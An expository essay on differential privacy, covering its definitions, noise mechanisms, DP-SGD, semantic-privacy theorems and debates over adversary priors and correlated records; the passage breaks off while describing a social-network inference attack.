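# Differential privacy against any prior knowledge, and what privacy audits can show about it

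## Background: noise, neighbouring datasets and what an adversary believes

Differential privacy is a mathematical condition on algorithms that publish something computed from personal records, such as a table of counts or a trained machine-learning model. An algorithm meets the condition if changing any one person's record barely changes the probability of any result it might publish. The definition dates from a 2006 conference paper, whose journal version is *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* by Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017). According to the US standards agency NIST, the US Census Bureau and large technology companies have since used differential privacy. NIST issued *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* by Near, Darais and colleagues (2025) to help organisations assess promises a software vendor might make, such as that nobody could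 ever re-identify a person in a protected database.

Data holders had earlier relied on removing names, but outsiders re-identified people in the search logs that AOL released and in the dataset that Netflix released for a contest. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) lists both among the failures that created the demand for a rigorous definition of privacy.

### The definition

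A *mechanism* is a randomised algorithm that takes a dataset and releases an output. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (Kifer, Abowd and colleagues, 2022) shows why the randomness is essential, using an imaginary census respondent called Jessie, a woman of 52. Suppose the census office publishes the exact number of 52-year-old women, 523, which would have been 522 without Jessie's record. A stranger learns almost nothing about her from this number, but someone who already knows of the other 522 learns her age and sex. What the number reveals therefore depends on what the reader already knows, and nobody can list everything that every reader knows. Differential privacy avoids the need for such a list. It makes the published number random and compares how likely 523, or any other number, is with Jessie's record and without it.

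Two datasets that differ in one person's record are *neighbouring datasets*. "Differ" can mean two things. Under replacement, the datasets are the same size, but one person's record has different contents. Under addition or removal, one dataset contains a record that the other lacks. The Census Bureau used replacement for the 2020 census because it had already published the exact population, 331,449,281, so the dataset's size was public. Replacing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, so a guarantee stated for addition or removal can become up to twice as weak when restated for replacement.

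Write M for the mechanism, D and D′ for two neighbouring datasets, and S for any set of possible outputs. The mechanism is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every such set,

Pr(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(M(D′) ∈ S).

The datasets are fixed, so the probabilities come only from the mechanism's own randomness. The number e is about 2.718, and ε (epsilon) is zero or larger. At ε = 0 the two datasets produce outputs with identical probabilities, so the output carries no information about the data. One person's record can raise the probability of an output by at most about 10% at ε = 0.1, by a factor of 2.7 at ε = 1, and by a factor of 148 at ε = 5. D and D′ can swap places, so the same factor also limits how far a record can lower a probability. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of an output under one dataset divided by its probability under the other, and ε is an upper bound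 on its logarithm. This bound must hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets, including ones that nobody will ever collect.

Two properties make the definition practical. Further computation on the output cannot increase ε, as long as it does not use the data again. The ε values of separate releases also add up. For example, a mechanism with ε = 0.5 and another with ε = 1, run on the same records, together satisfy the definition with ε of at most 1.5.

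Many mechanisms in use meet only a looser condition, (ε, δ)-differential privacy:

Pr(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

Here δ (delta) is a small additive allowance, and the case δ = 0 is called pure differential privacy. Kifer and colleagues point out that δ is not the probability that the likelihood ratio exceeds e^ε, although people often read it that way. A mechanism that publishes the entire dataset with probability δ, and otherwise publishes nothing, satisfies the condition even with ε = 0. The usual advice is therefore to keep δ far below 1/n, where n is the number of people in the dataset.

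### Randomised response and Bayes' rule

The simplest private mechanism is a survey technique from 1965 that lets people answer embarrassing questions without incriminating themselves. *Intro to Differential Privacy, Properties, Randomized Response* (Ligett, 2016) teaches a version in which the respondent secretly flips a coin. If it lands tails, she answers truthfully. If it lands heads, she flips again and answers "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth.

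If the truth is yes, she answers "yes" when the first coin lands tails (probability 1/2) or both coins land heads (probability 1/4), for a total probability of 3/4. If the truth is no, she answers "yes" only when both coins land heads, with probability 1/4. The likelihood ratio is therefore (3/4)/(1/4) = 3 for the answer "yes" and 1/3 for the answer "no". No output has a ratio above 3 in either direction, so e^ε = 3 and ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. A mechanism of this kind with a different ε gives the true answer with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 52.5% at ε = 0.1 and over 99% at ε = 5.

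The survey still works. If a share s of the population would truthfully say yes, the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + s/2. An analyst who sees 40% "yes" in a large sample can estimate s as 30%, without knowing whether any particular "yes" was true.

What does one "yes" teach an adversary about the person who gave it? The answer depends on the *prior*, the adversary's belief before seeing the output. The belief afterwards is the *posterior*, and Bayes' rule links the two. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

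posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds.

An adversary who thinks the truth is equally likely to be yes or no has a prior of 1/2 and prior odds of 1. A "yes" raises the odds to 3 × 1 = 3, a probability of 3/4. A "no" lowers them to 1/3, a probability of 1/4.

The same arithmetic applies to any mechanism when the adversary has narrowed the possibilities to two neighbouring datasets, as happens when he knows every record but one. Pure differential privacy then limits the change in his odds to a factor of e^ε in either direction. *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (Kazan, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a manager who receives a noisy count of how many employees feel unsupported. If the manager starts out 50% sure that a particular employee complained, and the count satisfies pure differential privacy with ε = 0.1, he ends up between 48% and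 52% sure.

Most adversaries are less sure of the other records than that. In *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy*, Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008) describe a prior as a probability for every possible dataset. After seeing an output, the adversary multiplies each dataset's prior probability by the probability that the mechanism would produce that output from it, then rescales the results to sum to 1. The prior includes any outside knowledge, such as how one person's record relates to another's.

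### Noise for a count and for a trained model

The standard method for numerical results is to compute the true answer and add random noise. The noise must be large enough to mask the largest change that one person's record could cause, which Dwork and colleagues call the sensitivity. A count has sensitivity 1, however many records the dataset holds, because one person can change it by at most 1.

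The *Laplace mechanism* draws its noise from a distribution that peaks at zero and falls away exponentially on both sides. For a count, the probability density of noise of size y is proportional to e^(−ε|y|). In Jessie's case, the published number scatters around 523 with her record and around 522 without it. The distances from any output to 523 and to 522 differ by at most 1, so the two densities differ by a factor of at most e^ε, as the definition requires. The noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4/ε, or about 14 at ε = 0.1, which is tolerable for a count of 523 but would make a count of 5 useless.

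The *Gaussian mechanism* uses the normal distribution instead. Its tails fall off faster, and this has an awkward consequence. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio at output y in Jessie's case is (y − 522.5)/σ², which grows without limit as y does. No ε can cap it, so the mechanism never satisfies pure differential privacy. Very large outputs are very rare, though, and a small δ takes care of them. Let μ be the sensitivity divided by σ. The exact relation, as Dong and colleagues state it, is

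δ = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε × Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. A single mechanism thus satisfies a whole curve of (ε, δ) pairs. For a count with noise of standard deviation 1, δ is about 0.13 at ε = 1, about 0.02 at ε = 2 and about 0.00005 at ε = 4. Anyone who quotes one of these pairs alone is describing one point on the curve.

*DP-SGD*, the standard method for training neural networks privately, also relies on Gaussian noise. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) set out its now usual form. Ordinary training repeats a small step many times. Each step picks some training examples, computes how changing the model's parameters would change the error on each one (the example's gradient), and moves the parameters in the opposite direction to the average gradient to reduce the error. DP-SGD first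 clips each example's gradient, shrinking it to a chosen length C if it is longer, which limits how far any one example can move the model in that step. It then adds Gaussian noise in proportion to C before updating the parameters. Clipping is needed because a training step, unlike a count, has no known sensitivity without it.

Every training step adds some privacy loss, and a run has thousands of steps, so the total ε depends heavily on how the analyst adds up the losses. For a run of 10,000 steps, each using a random 1% of the data, with a noise multiplier of 4 and δ = 0.00001, Abadi and colleagues proved that ε is about 1.26. The best general theorem available to them would have given 9.34 for the same run. The ε that a developer reports is therefore an upper limit from a proof, and the true leakage may be smaller. The noise also reduces accuracy. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning*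 (2025), a survey, reports that the loss of accuracy with DP-SGD is often marked and that the results depend heavily on settings such as C, the noise level and the batch size.

### Telling two datasets apart

The definition can also be read without reference to beliefs. In this reading, an adversary has two datasets, D with Jessie's record and D′ without it. He sees one output and must say which dataset produced it. The false positive rate, α, is how often he says Jessie's record was present when it was absent, and the false negative rate, β, is how often he says it was absent when it was present.

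Let S be the set of outputs at which he says "there". Under D the output lands in S with probability 1 − β, and under D′ with probability α. Putting these into the definition gives

1 − β ≤ e^ε × α + δ,

and doing the same for the outputs at which he says "absent" gives 1 − α ≤ e^ε × β + δ. No method of attack can beat these limits, whatever computing power stands behind it. Randomised response reaches them exactly: an adversary who believes every answer has α = β = 1/4, and 3/4 = 3 × 1/4.

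These limits also cap detection rates, which Kifer and colleagues tabulate for pure differential privacy. Each entry below is the largest share of cases in which an adversary could correctly detect the record at a given false positive rate.

| False positive rate | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1% | 1.6% | 2.7% | 7.4% | 54.6% |
| 5% | 5.5% | 8.2% | 13.6% | 36.9% | 98.3% |
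| 10% | 11.1% | 16.5% | 27.2% | 73.9% | 98.4% |

An adversary who guessed blindly would detect the record at the same rate as he raised false alarms. At ε = 0.1 he can do hardly better than that, but at ε = 4 the guarantee rules out very little. The right-hand column describes a mechanism that reveals as much about one person as ε allows. Most real mechanisms divide ε among many statistics and leak less about each person.

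By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the adversary's best strategy is to compute the likelihood ratio of the output and say "there" whenever it passes a threshold. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by this same ratio. Moving the threshold lowers one error rate and raises the other. The *trade-off function* gives the lowest false negative rate that any test can achieve at each false positive rate α. If the output carries no information, the function is the straight line 1 − α. The more a mechanism leaks, the further its curve falls below that line.

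Dong and colleagues used this curve to define *f-differential privacy*, or f-DP. A mechanism satisfies f-DP if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets, the trade-off function lies on or above a chosen curve f. Ordinary (ε, δ)-differential privacy is the special case in which f consists of straight segments. *Composition Theorems for f-Differential Privacy* (2025) notes that ε and δ can be read from the slopes of the graph. The steeper segment has slope −e^ε and starts at height 1 − δ.

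The most important family of curves comes from *Gaussian differential privacy*, which has a parameter μ. It guarantees that detecting a person's record is at least as hard as deciding whether a single number came from a normal distribution centred on 0 or one centred on μ, both with standard deviation 1. The Gaussian mechanism satisfies this with the μ defined above, so a count with noise of standard deviation 2 has μ = 0.5. Dong and colleagues judge μ = 0.5 reasonably private and μ = 1 borderline. At μ = 3 an adversary can hold both error rates to about 7%, and at μ = 6 to about 0.1%. Dong and colleagues also proved that the combined curve of many small private steps approaches a Gaussian one, so the family suits DP-SGD.

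None of these definitions includes a prior, so Dwork and colleagues could say that the guarantee holds "no matter what an adversary knows ahead of time". But an experimenter who attacks a mechanism to measure its leakage must choose the datasets, the target and how often to include the target's record. That frequency is the prior probability that the record is present.

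## What "whatever the adversary knows" can mean

The claim that an output reveals little about a person, whatever the adversary knew beforehand, depends on what we compare the adversary's conclusions with. We can compare them with what he believed before he saw the output, or with what he would have concluded from the same output if the mechanism had not used that person's record. Pure differential privacy keeps every adversary's conclusions close to what they would have been without the record. It does not keep them close to his earlier beliefs, and no useful mechanism could do that for every adversary.

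### Dalenius's aim

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that nobody should be able to learn anything about an individual from a statistical database that they could not have learned without it. Dwork published a proof in *Differential Privacy* (2006) that no useful database can meet this aim. Dwork and Naor gave the full proof in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* (2010).

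Both papers open with the same example. Suppose a person's exact height is sensitive, and a database gives the average height of women of each nationality. An adversary has heard that the radio presenter Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. He learns little from that alone, but once he looks up the average, he knows her height.

Terry Gross need not be in the database, so no treatment of her record could prevent this. The noise added for differential privacy would not prevent it either. Suppose the database holds the heights of 10,000 women, all between 140 and 200 cm tall. Replacing one of them changes the average by at most 0.006 cm, so adding Laplace noise with a standard deviation of 0.085 cm to the average is enough for ε = 0.1. That is a strong guarantee for the women in the database, but the adversary still learns Terry Gross's height to within about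 a millimetre.

Kasiviswanathan and Smith give a less artificial case. A health insurer that knew of no link between smoking and lung disease reads a study that finds one, and raises all smokers' premiums. Alice, who smokes, pays more whether or not she took part in the study. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the insurer thinks either 1% or 15% of smokers get the disease and considers the two rates equally likely, so it gives Alice an 8% chance. A study of 1,000 smokers then publishes its number of cases with ε = 0.1, adding noise with a standard deviation of about 14. The published number will be near 10 or near 150, and the noise is too small to hide which rate is right. If the number is near 150, the insurer's probability for Alice rises to about 15%, which is almost double and well above an increase by a factor of e^0.1, or about 1.1.

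Dwork and Naor's theorem extends the height example to every mechanism and every notion of a privacy breach. It has four premises:

1. The release is useful. There is a list of yes-or-no questions about the data whose answers an analyst learns from the release. Dwork and Naor call the list of answers the utility vector.
2. Nobody can predict the answers well. If the secret takes ℓ bits to write down, even the likeliest utility vector has a probability somewhat below 2^(−3ℓ).
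3. There is something to disclose. With probability at least 1 − γ, the dataset contains a secret of ℓ bits whose disclosure counts as a breach. Any test that takes the dataset and a claimed secret, and answers yes or no, may define what counts.
4. The release is safe by itself. An adversary who sees it but has no outside information can produce a breach with probability at most μ, a small number.

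From these premises, Dwork and Naor construct a hint that is harmless until it is combined with the release. In the simplest case, the secret is a single bit, such as whether Alice has a certain illness. Suppose the release will show whether the median income rose last year, and that beforehand a rise is as likely as not. Someone who has seen the data tells the adversary either "Alice is ill if and only if the median income rose" or "Alice is ill if and only if it did not", whichever is true. The adversary learns nothing about Alice's illness from the hint alone, but can work out whether she is ill once the release shows whether the median income rose.

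To encrypt a longer secret, the informant needs ℓ bits that look random to outsiders but that the adversary can compute from the release. He gets them by applying a randomness extractor to the utility vector. An extractor is a function that turns a long, partly predictable string into a shorter one that is almost uniformly random. He encrypts the secret with these bits as the key and gives the adversary the result as a hint. The adversary reads the utility vector off the release, computes the key and recovers the secret with probability at least 1 − γ. Someone with the hint but no release succeeds with probability at most μ + η + 2^(−ℓ), where η is the extractor's small error. The unpredictability premise requires 3ℓ bits, although the key needs only ℓ, because the secret may itself reveal part of the utility vector.

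The conclusion is the same if noise makes the released answers only approximately correct. The informant can then use a fuzzy extractor, which produces the same key from any version of the answers with few enough errors. The utility vector does have to be somewhat less predictable than when the answers are exact.

Dwork and Naor concede that their adversary is "arguably contrived". They prove that a damaging hint exists for each useful mechanism, but leave open whether real adversaries are likely to have it. Still, a promise that covers anything an adversary might know must cover that hint. The promise also can't rely on the attack being difficult, because the hint is easy to make and use if the secret is easy to find in the data.

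Cryptographers achieve something very like Dalenius's aim, since with a good cipher an eavesdropper learns nothing about the message from the ciphertext. Dwork attributes the difference between encryption and statistical releases to the key, which the recipient has and the eavesdropper lacks. A statistical release has no key, because the intended analyst may also be the adversary.

### The informed adversary

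The 2006 paper by Dwork and colleagues that introduced differential privacy compared the adversary's prior and posterior beliefs but, according to Kasiviswanathan and Smith, only for "informed beliefs", in which the adversary is certain of every record except one.

If an adversary knows every record but one, differential privacy limits how much the output can change his belief about the remaining record, even when that record could have many values. Any two datasets he considers possible are neighbours, so the probabilities they give the observed output differ by a factor of at most e^ε. Bayes' rule multiplies his prior for each value by the matching probability and divides by the prior-weighted average of these probabilities. That average lies between the smallest and largest of them, so his posterior for each value is between e^(−ε) and e^ε times his prior. At ε = 0.1, a belief of 30% ends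 up between about 27% and 33%.

The smoking and height examples are not a problem with this adversary, because he has nothing left to learn about the population. If he knows 999 of the 1,000 records in the smoking study, he has already found the link and revised his view of Alice. He has also worked out Terry Gross's height already if he knows the heights of all the Lithuanian women in the database.

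The limit on how far an informed adversary's belief can move from its prior does not always hold for an adversary who knows less. The insurer knew far less than an informed adversary, yet its belief rose from 8% to 15% at ε = 0.1, far more than an informed adversary's could. This is a counterexample to Gong and Meng (2020), who state in *Congenial Differential Privacy under Mandated Disclosure* that the limit of e^(±ε) holds for every prior an analyst may hold about one record. Their short proof works only if the analyst's beliefs about the other records do not depend on that record.

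In *Bounds on the Posterior-to-Prior Ratios for Inclusion Belief under Bounded Differential Privacy*, Sørensen, Christensen and colleagues (2026) study how far a release can shift the belief that someone is in the dataset. They derive bounds for an adversary who knows all participants but one, and say these bounds "apply to any adversary". This claim is also too strong if read without restriction. An adversary who believes that Alice and fifty colleagues either all took part or all stayed away could learn a great deal about whether she took part from a noisy count of participants from her firm.

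### Conclusions with and without the record

Dwork and Frank McSherry's interpretation, as Kasiviswanathan and Smith report it, is instead that an adversary should reach the same conclusions whether or not the dataset includes a given person's data.

Kifer and colleagues defend this change by arguing that an unwanted inference is a privacy breach only if the person's own record caused it. One of their examples is the first Cancer Prevention Study, which ended in 1972 and linked smoking to cancer. An insurer can use that link to infer that a chain smoker born in the 1980s has a high risk of cancer. The inference may cost the smoker money, but the study cannot have breached the privacy of someone who was born after it ended.

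To isolate the effect of Jessie's record, Kifer and colleagues imagine that the Census Bureau swaps it for a fixed one, such as a 60-year-old man's, before running the mechanism. Anything an adversary could then infer about Jessie comes from other people's records. Only the difference between those inferences and the ones possible with Jessie's real record counts against the mechanism.

This promise is narrower than Dalenius's. Dwork acknowledges that a damaging disclosure can still happen. The person knows only that including her data will not cause it, and that she could not have prevented it by leaving her data out.

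Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy*, gave an early Bayesian version of the idea, and Kasiviswanathan and Smith later worked it out in full. Let D be a dataset of n records, and let D₋ᵢ be the same dataset with person i's record replaced by a fixed default value. Write b(D) for the adversary's prior probability of D. Kasiviswanathan and Smith define n + 1 games:

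- In Game 0, which is what really happens, the mechanism M runs on D.
- In Game i, for each i from 1 to n, it runs on D₋ᵢ, so it uses everyone's record except person i's.

For an output t, the adversary's posteriors in Game 0 and Game i are

b₀(D | t) = Pr(M(D) = t) × b(D) / Σ Pr(M(Z) = t) × b(Z)

bᵢ(D | t) = Pr(M(D₋ᵢ) = t) × b(D) / Σ Pr(M(Z₋ᵢ) = t) × b(Z)

with both sums running over every possible dataset Z. Each posterior is a belief about the true dataset, including person i's true record. In Game i the adversary can still learn about person i, but only through what his prior tells him about how that record relates to the others.

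The *statistical difference* between two distributions is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to the same statement. Kasiviswanathan and Smith call a mechanism *ε-semantically private* if the statistical difference between b₀ and bᵢ is at most ε for every prior b, every output t and every person i.

In the smoking example, the insurer's estimate for Alice rises from 8% to about 15% in the game that leaves out her record, so that rise comes from the other 999 records. If the study did use her record, the estimate lies between about 13.8% and 16.3%. Her participation can therefore shift it by little more than one percentage point.

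### From the definition to semantic privacy

Kasiviswanathan and Smith link the two definitions in Theorem 2.2, which they credit to Dwork and McSherry. The forward direction is the claim that an ε-differentially private mechanism is semantically private with bound e^ε − 1, but the printed proof starts from a mechanism that is ε/2-differentially private.

1. Z and Z₋ᵢ differ in at most one record. So for every dataset Z, Pr(M(Z) = t) lies between e^(−ε/2) and e^(ε/2) times Pr(M(Z₋ᵢ) = t).
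2. Divide b₀(D | t) by bᵢ(D | t). The prior b(D) cancels, which leaves a product of two fractions: [Pr(M(D) = t) / Pr(M(D₋ᵢ) = t)] × [Σ Pr(M(Z₋ᵢ) = t) × b(Z) / Σ Pr(M(Z) = t) × b(Z)].
3. By line 1, the left-hand fraction lies between e^(−ε/2) and e^(ε/2). So does the right-hand one, because line 1 holds for each pair of matching terms in the sums and therefore for the sums themselves.
4. The product thus lies between e^(−ε) and e^ε, for every D.
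5. If b₀ never exceeds e^ε times bᵢ, then no statement can be more than e^ε − 1 likelier under b₀ than under bᵢ. The same holds with the two swapped, so the statistical difference is at most e^ε − 1.
6. The argument used no special property of b, i or t, so it holds for all of them.

Starting from ε-differential privacy, as in the theorem's statement, gives factors of e^(±ε) in line 1, a product between e^(−2ε) and e^(2ε) in line 4, and a final bound of e^(2ε) − 1, which is weaker than the theorem's. The theorem is still true, because line 5 is looser than it needs to be and a more careful last step gives a stronger bound than the theorem requires.

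Let W(Z) be Pr(M(Z) = t) divided by Pr(M(Z₋ᵢ) = t). Under ε-differential privacy, W(Z) lies between e^(−ε) and e^ε. The formulas for the two posteriors show that b₀(D | t) is proportional to W(D) × bᵢ(D | t), so multiplying the Game i belief in each dataset D by W(D), then rescaling so that the beliefs sum to 1, gives the Game 0 beliefs.

For any statement about the data, the reweighting multiplies the total belief in datasets where the statement is true by at most e^ε, and the total belief in datasets where it is false by at least e^(−ε). The odds that the statement is true therefore rise by a factor of at most e^(2ε), and by the same reasoning they fall by at most that factor.

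How far can such a factor move a probability? Kazan and colleagues proved that changing the odds by a factor of e^ε moves a probability by at most tanh(ε/4), where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. The move is largest when it is symmetric about one half. With e^(2ε) in place of e^ε, the extreme case goes from odds of e^(−ε) to odds of e^ε, which is a change in probability of

(e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1) = tanh(ε/2).

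This is the theorem's bound of e^ε − 1 divided by a number greater than 2, so the true limit is less than half of what the theorem states.

| ε | Printed steps, starting from ε: e^(2ε) − 1 | Theorem as stated: e^ε − 1 | Direct reweighting: tanh(ε/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.221 | 0.105 | 0.050 |
| 0.5 | 1.718 | 0.649 | 0.245 |
| 1 | 6.389 | 1.718 | 0.462 |
| 2 | 53.6 | 6.389 | 0.762 |

Statistical difference is at most 1, so entries above 1 impose no limit. The stated bound exceeds 1 once ε passes about 0.69, whereas tanh(ε/2) stays below 1 for every ε.

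Pathiraja and Reiter (2026), in *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy*, derive the same ratio of e^(±2ε) for neighbours that differ by one added or removed record. They compare a release that includes the person with one that leaves her out, and split the ratio of the posteriors into two factors of at most e^ε each.

### Why the adversary's knowledge and computing power drop out

The argument holds for any b. Differential privacy bounds W for each dataset separately, regardless of what the adversary believes. The prior only sets the weights in an average, and any weighted average of numbers between e^(−ε) and e^ε stays in that range. So b can include the remark about Terry Gross, Dwork and Naor's encrypted hint, or a firm belief that certain records are correlated.

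The adversary's knowledge may also include data that somebody else has published. Ganta and colleagues give the example of two hospitals that each release a table of patients, with ages and zip codes coarsened so that several patients always look alike. Alice's employer knows that she is 28, lives in zip code 13012 and has visited both hospitals. Her details match four rows in one table and six in the other, and AIDS is the only condition that appears in both sets. Neither hospital could have foreseen this from its own table. If the second hospital had used a differentially private mechanism, the first table would have been part of the employer's prior, and the second release would have led him to nearly the same conclusions with Alice's record as without it.

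The adversary may know anything except the mechanism's random draws, which he could use to subtract the noise. The formulas for the posteriors even require him to use the mechanism's true output probabilities, and Kifer and colleagues assume that its source code is public.

The guarantee holds however much computing power the adversary has, because the theorem applies to the exact result of Bayes' rule. Calculating that result requires summing over every possible dataset, which nobody could do for a census. A weaker adversary will compute something cruder from the output, and further computation cannot increase ε. Differential privacy therefore does not need the assumption, usual in encryption, that some mathematical problem is too hard for an attacker to solve in time.

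The definition of differential privacy contains no adversary, and the theorem covers every prior. People sometimes say the definition assumes an adversary who knows every record but one, but this informed adversary is only one case. His prior puts all its weight on datasets that agree everywhere except in record i. The dataset Z₋ᵢ is therefore always the same for him, so he learns nothing from the output of Game i, and bᵢ equals b. The comparison of 2006 works for him because what he would have concluded without the record is what he believed beforehand. The guarantee also holds when the adversary knows less, so the fact that hardly anyone knows that much is not a good objection to the definition.

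A prior can also contain information that does a person great harm before any release. Pathiraja and Reiter use the example of a Crohn's disease study with 1,095 participants, about half of whom have the disease, compared with about 0.125% of the population. Someone who learns that Alice is a participant can raise their estimate of the odds that she is ill about 800-fold without seeing any results. Differential privacy limits only what the output adds to that knowledge.

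### Which comparison yields which bound

Kazan and colleagues sort earlier work by how it separates what a release reveals about one person from what it reveals about the population. Some authors assume an adversary who knows all the other records, called the informed adversary. Some assume that the records are independent, which Kazan and colleagues consider unreasonable for data such as records of a contagious disease. Others compare the adversary's posterior with the one the adversary would have reached if the target's record had been left out. Kazan and colleagues do not rank these approaches in general, but they adopt the informed adversary because they find it the easiest to explain to the public.

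In their version he also knows the target's attributes, and is unsure only whether the target is in the dataset. They prove that a mechanism satisfies pure differential privacy exactly when his posterior lies between e^(−ε) and e^ε times his prior for every dataset, target and prior. They also show that his probability can change by at most tanh(ε/4) in either direction. The table lists these limits beside those for other adversaries.

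| What is compared | Adversary | Limit on the ratio of probabilities | Largest change at ε = 0.1 | Largest change at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior and prior | Anyone | None | No limit | No limit |
| Posterior and prior | Knows all other records | e^(±ε) | 2.5 points | 24.5 points |
| Posteriors with and without the record | Anyone | e^(±2ε) | 5.0 points | 46.2 points |

The informed adversary has the tighter limits because all the datasets he considers possible are neighbours of one another. Other adversaries may consider datasets that differ in many records. Person i's record can then raise the output's probability under one of these datasets by a factor of e^ε and lower it under another by the same factor.

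A bound on its own is therefore easy to misapply. The manager who stayed between 48% and 52% sure that a particular employee had complained was an informed adversary, who knew everyone else's answer. Suppose instead that he knows nobody's answer and doesn't know how common complaints are. If he reads that roughly 900 of his 1,000 employees feel unsupported, he will be about 90% sure that this employee is one of them. With ε = 0.1, he would have reached almost the same figure if the mechanism had ignored that employee's answer.

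## Whether the promise assumes that records are independent

People's records often depend on one another, since relatives share genes and infections, and friends visit the same places. From 2011 onwards, several researchers wrote that differential privacy assumes independent records and loses its force without them. Its inventors replied that it makes no such assumption. Both sides accept the same theorems but compare different things. ε-differential privacy limits the difference that one person's record makes, even if records are correlated and whatever the adversary knows. But it limits how far an adversary's beliefs move from prior to posterior only if the records are independent or the adversary already knows all the others. The confusion has lasted, and the blog post *what can differentially privacy actually protect* (2024) still doubted that practitioners broadly understood what the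 definition means for correlated data.

### Ten relatives and a noisy count

Alice lives with nine relatives. An infection spreads so easily that either all ten have it or none do. An adversary knows this and thinks the two cases are equally likely. A health office publishes the number of infected people in the household, with Laplace noise at ε = 1.

The true count is 0 or 10, so the likelihood ratio at output y is e^(|y| − |y − 10|). For any output of 10 or more, the ratio is e^10, or about 22,000. If the family is infected, half of all outputs are that high, and each of these outputs raises the adversary's belief that Alice is infected from 50% to 99.995%. If the ten infections were independent, ε = 1 would keep that belief below about 73%.

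Now suppose the office replaces Alice's record with a healthy person's before it counts. The count is then 0 or 9, and the adversary, who knows about the replacement, reasons as follows.

| Published number | Belief that Alice is infected, her record used | Belief that Alice is infected, her record replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 99.995% | 99.988% |
| 8 | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 50% | 73% |
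| 2 | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| 0 or less | 0.005% | 0.012% |

The odds in the two columns never differ by more than a factor of e. That factor matters only when the published number falls near the middle, and it falls between 3 and 7 about 2.4% of the time. Otherwise, the adversary learns Alice's condition almost as well from her nine relatives' records as from all ten records.

People who say that differential privacy has failed Alice are comparing 50% with 99.995%, while those who say it has worked are comparing 99.988% with 99.995%. Hiding the family's shared condition to within a factor of e would take ten times as much noise, which would make a count for one household useless.

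### No free lunch

Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala proved a theorem in 2011 that generalises such cases. Machanavajjhala's lecture *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy* (2012) begins with a very weak definition of usefulness, under which a mechanism is useful if there are k datasets that an analyst can tell apart from the output with probability above 1 − γ, for some small γ. For k = 2, it would be enough to tell a table with fewer than 100 rows from one with more than a billion.

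A Laplace count passes this test easily. Suppose an analyst wants to tell apart two datasets of 1,000 people, one in which 500 have cancer and one in which all 1,000 do. At ε = 0.1, the noise moves the count more than 167 away from the truth about once in 17 million releases, so the analyst will practically never confuse the two.

By the theorem, for any such mechanism and any sensitive question with k possible answers, there is a prior under which all k answers are equally likely beforehand, but the adversary picks the right one with probability above 1 − γ after seeing the output. Such a prior matches each answer with one of the distinguishable datasets and gives each dataset a probability of 1/k. In the cancer example, the adversary might believe that either 500 people have cancer and Alice is not among them, or all 1,000 have it. The adversary can then tell from the noisy count whether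 Alice is ill.

The damaging knowledge here is the adversary's beliefs about how records are related, rather than an informant's hint as in Dwork and Naor, and the argument works even if the mechanism provides hardly any utility. Machanavajjhala also works out what protection against every prior would require. The factor of e^ε would have to hold between any two datasets, including one in which everybody has cancer and one in which nobody does, so the noise would have to be about as large as the population.

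Kifer and Machanavajjhala concluded that a useful definition of privacy has to assume something about the data. They later developed Pufferfish, a framework for stating such assumptions. In Pufferfish, differential privacy is equivalent to limiting the change in odds to a factor of e^ε for every adversary who believes that people's records are independent. This equivalence is the main reason for saying that differential privacy assumes independence.

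Like Dwork and Naor's hint, the theorem leaves open whether real adversaries hold such beliefs. Kifer and Machanavajjhala also gave more ordinary examples. *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (Tschantz, Sen and Datta, 2019) traces the dispute to Kifer and Machanavajjhala's demand that a definition should "hide the evidence of an individual's participation in the data generating process". Suppose Bob joins a social network and introduces Alice to Charlie, and the two become friends. Their friendship is evidence that Bob took part, but it would remain in the data even if Bob's account and all his links were deleted. In Machanavajjhala's version, one early friendship between members of two communities leads to many others. The number of links it produces can grow in proportion to the size of the network or faster, so noise that hides a single link will not hide whether the friendship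 existed. Kifer and Machanavajjhala believed that one record can contain all the evidence of a person's participation only if records are independent, and they offered independence as a rule of thumb for when to use differential privacy.

Another example, from *Differential Privacy and Publicly Known Constraints*, involves exact figures that are already public. A firm has m salary levels and once published exactly how many more employees each level has than level 1. It now releases the headcount at every level with Laplace noise. An adversary can subtract the known difference from each noisy headcount to get m estimates of the number at level 1, then average them. With 100 levels and ε = 1, the average has a standard deviation of about 0.14, so rounding it nearly always gives the exact number. If that number is 10 and the adversary knows that exactly nine of the other employees are at level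 1, he can infer that Alice is too.

The attack works just as well if the firm leaves Alice out of the new release, because her salary level affected the old figures. An adversary who knows everyone else's level does not even need the new release. He can count 20 people at level 2, subtract the published difference of 10, and find that level 1 has one more employee than he can name. Noise in a later release cannot hide Alice's level, because the exact figures already revealed it.

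### An attack through friendships

Liu, Chakraborty and Mittal (2016), in *Dependence Makes You Vulnerable*, looked for the problem in real data from Gowalla, a social network whose users shared their locations. Their sample covered 6,969 users around New York, San Francisco and Los Angeles, with 47,502 friendships among them. Each record listed the coordinates of a user's six most visited places. Liu and colleagues grouped the records into eight clusters, added Laplace noise to the cluster centres, and released the noisy centres.

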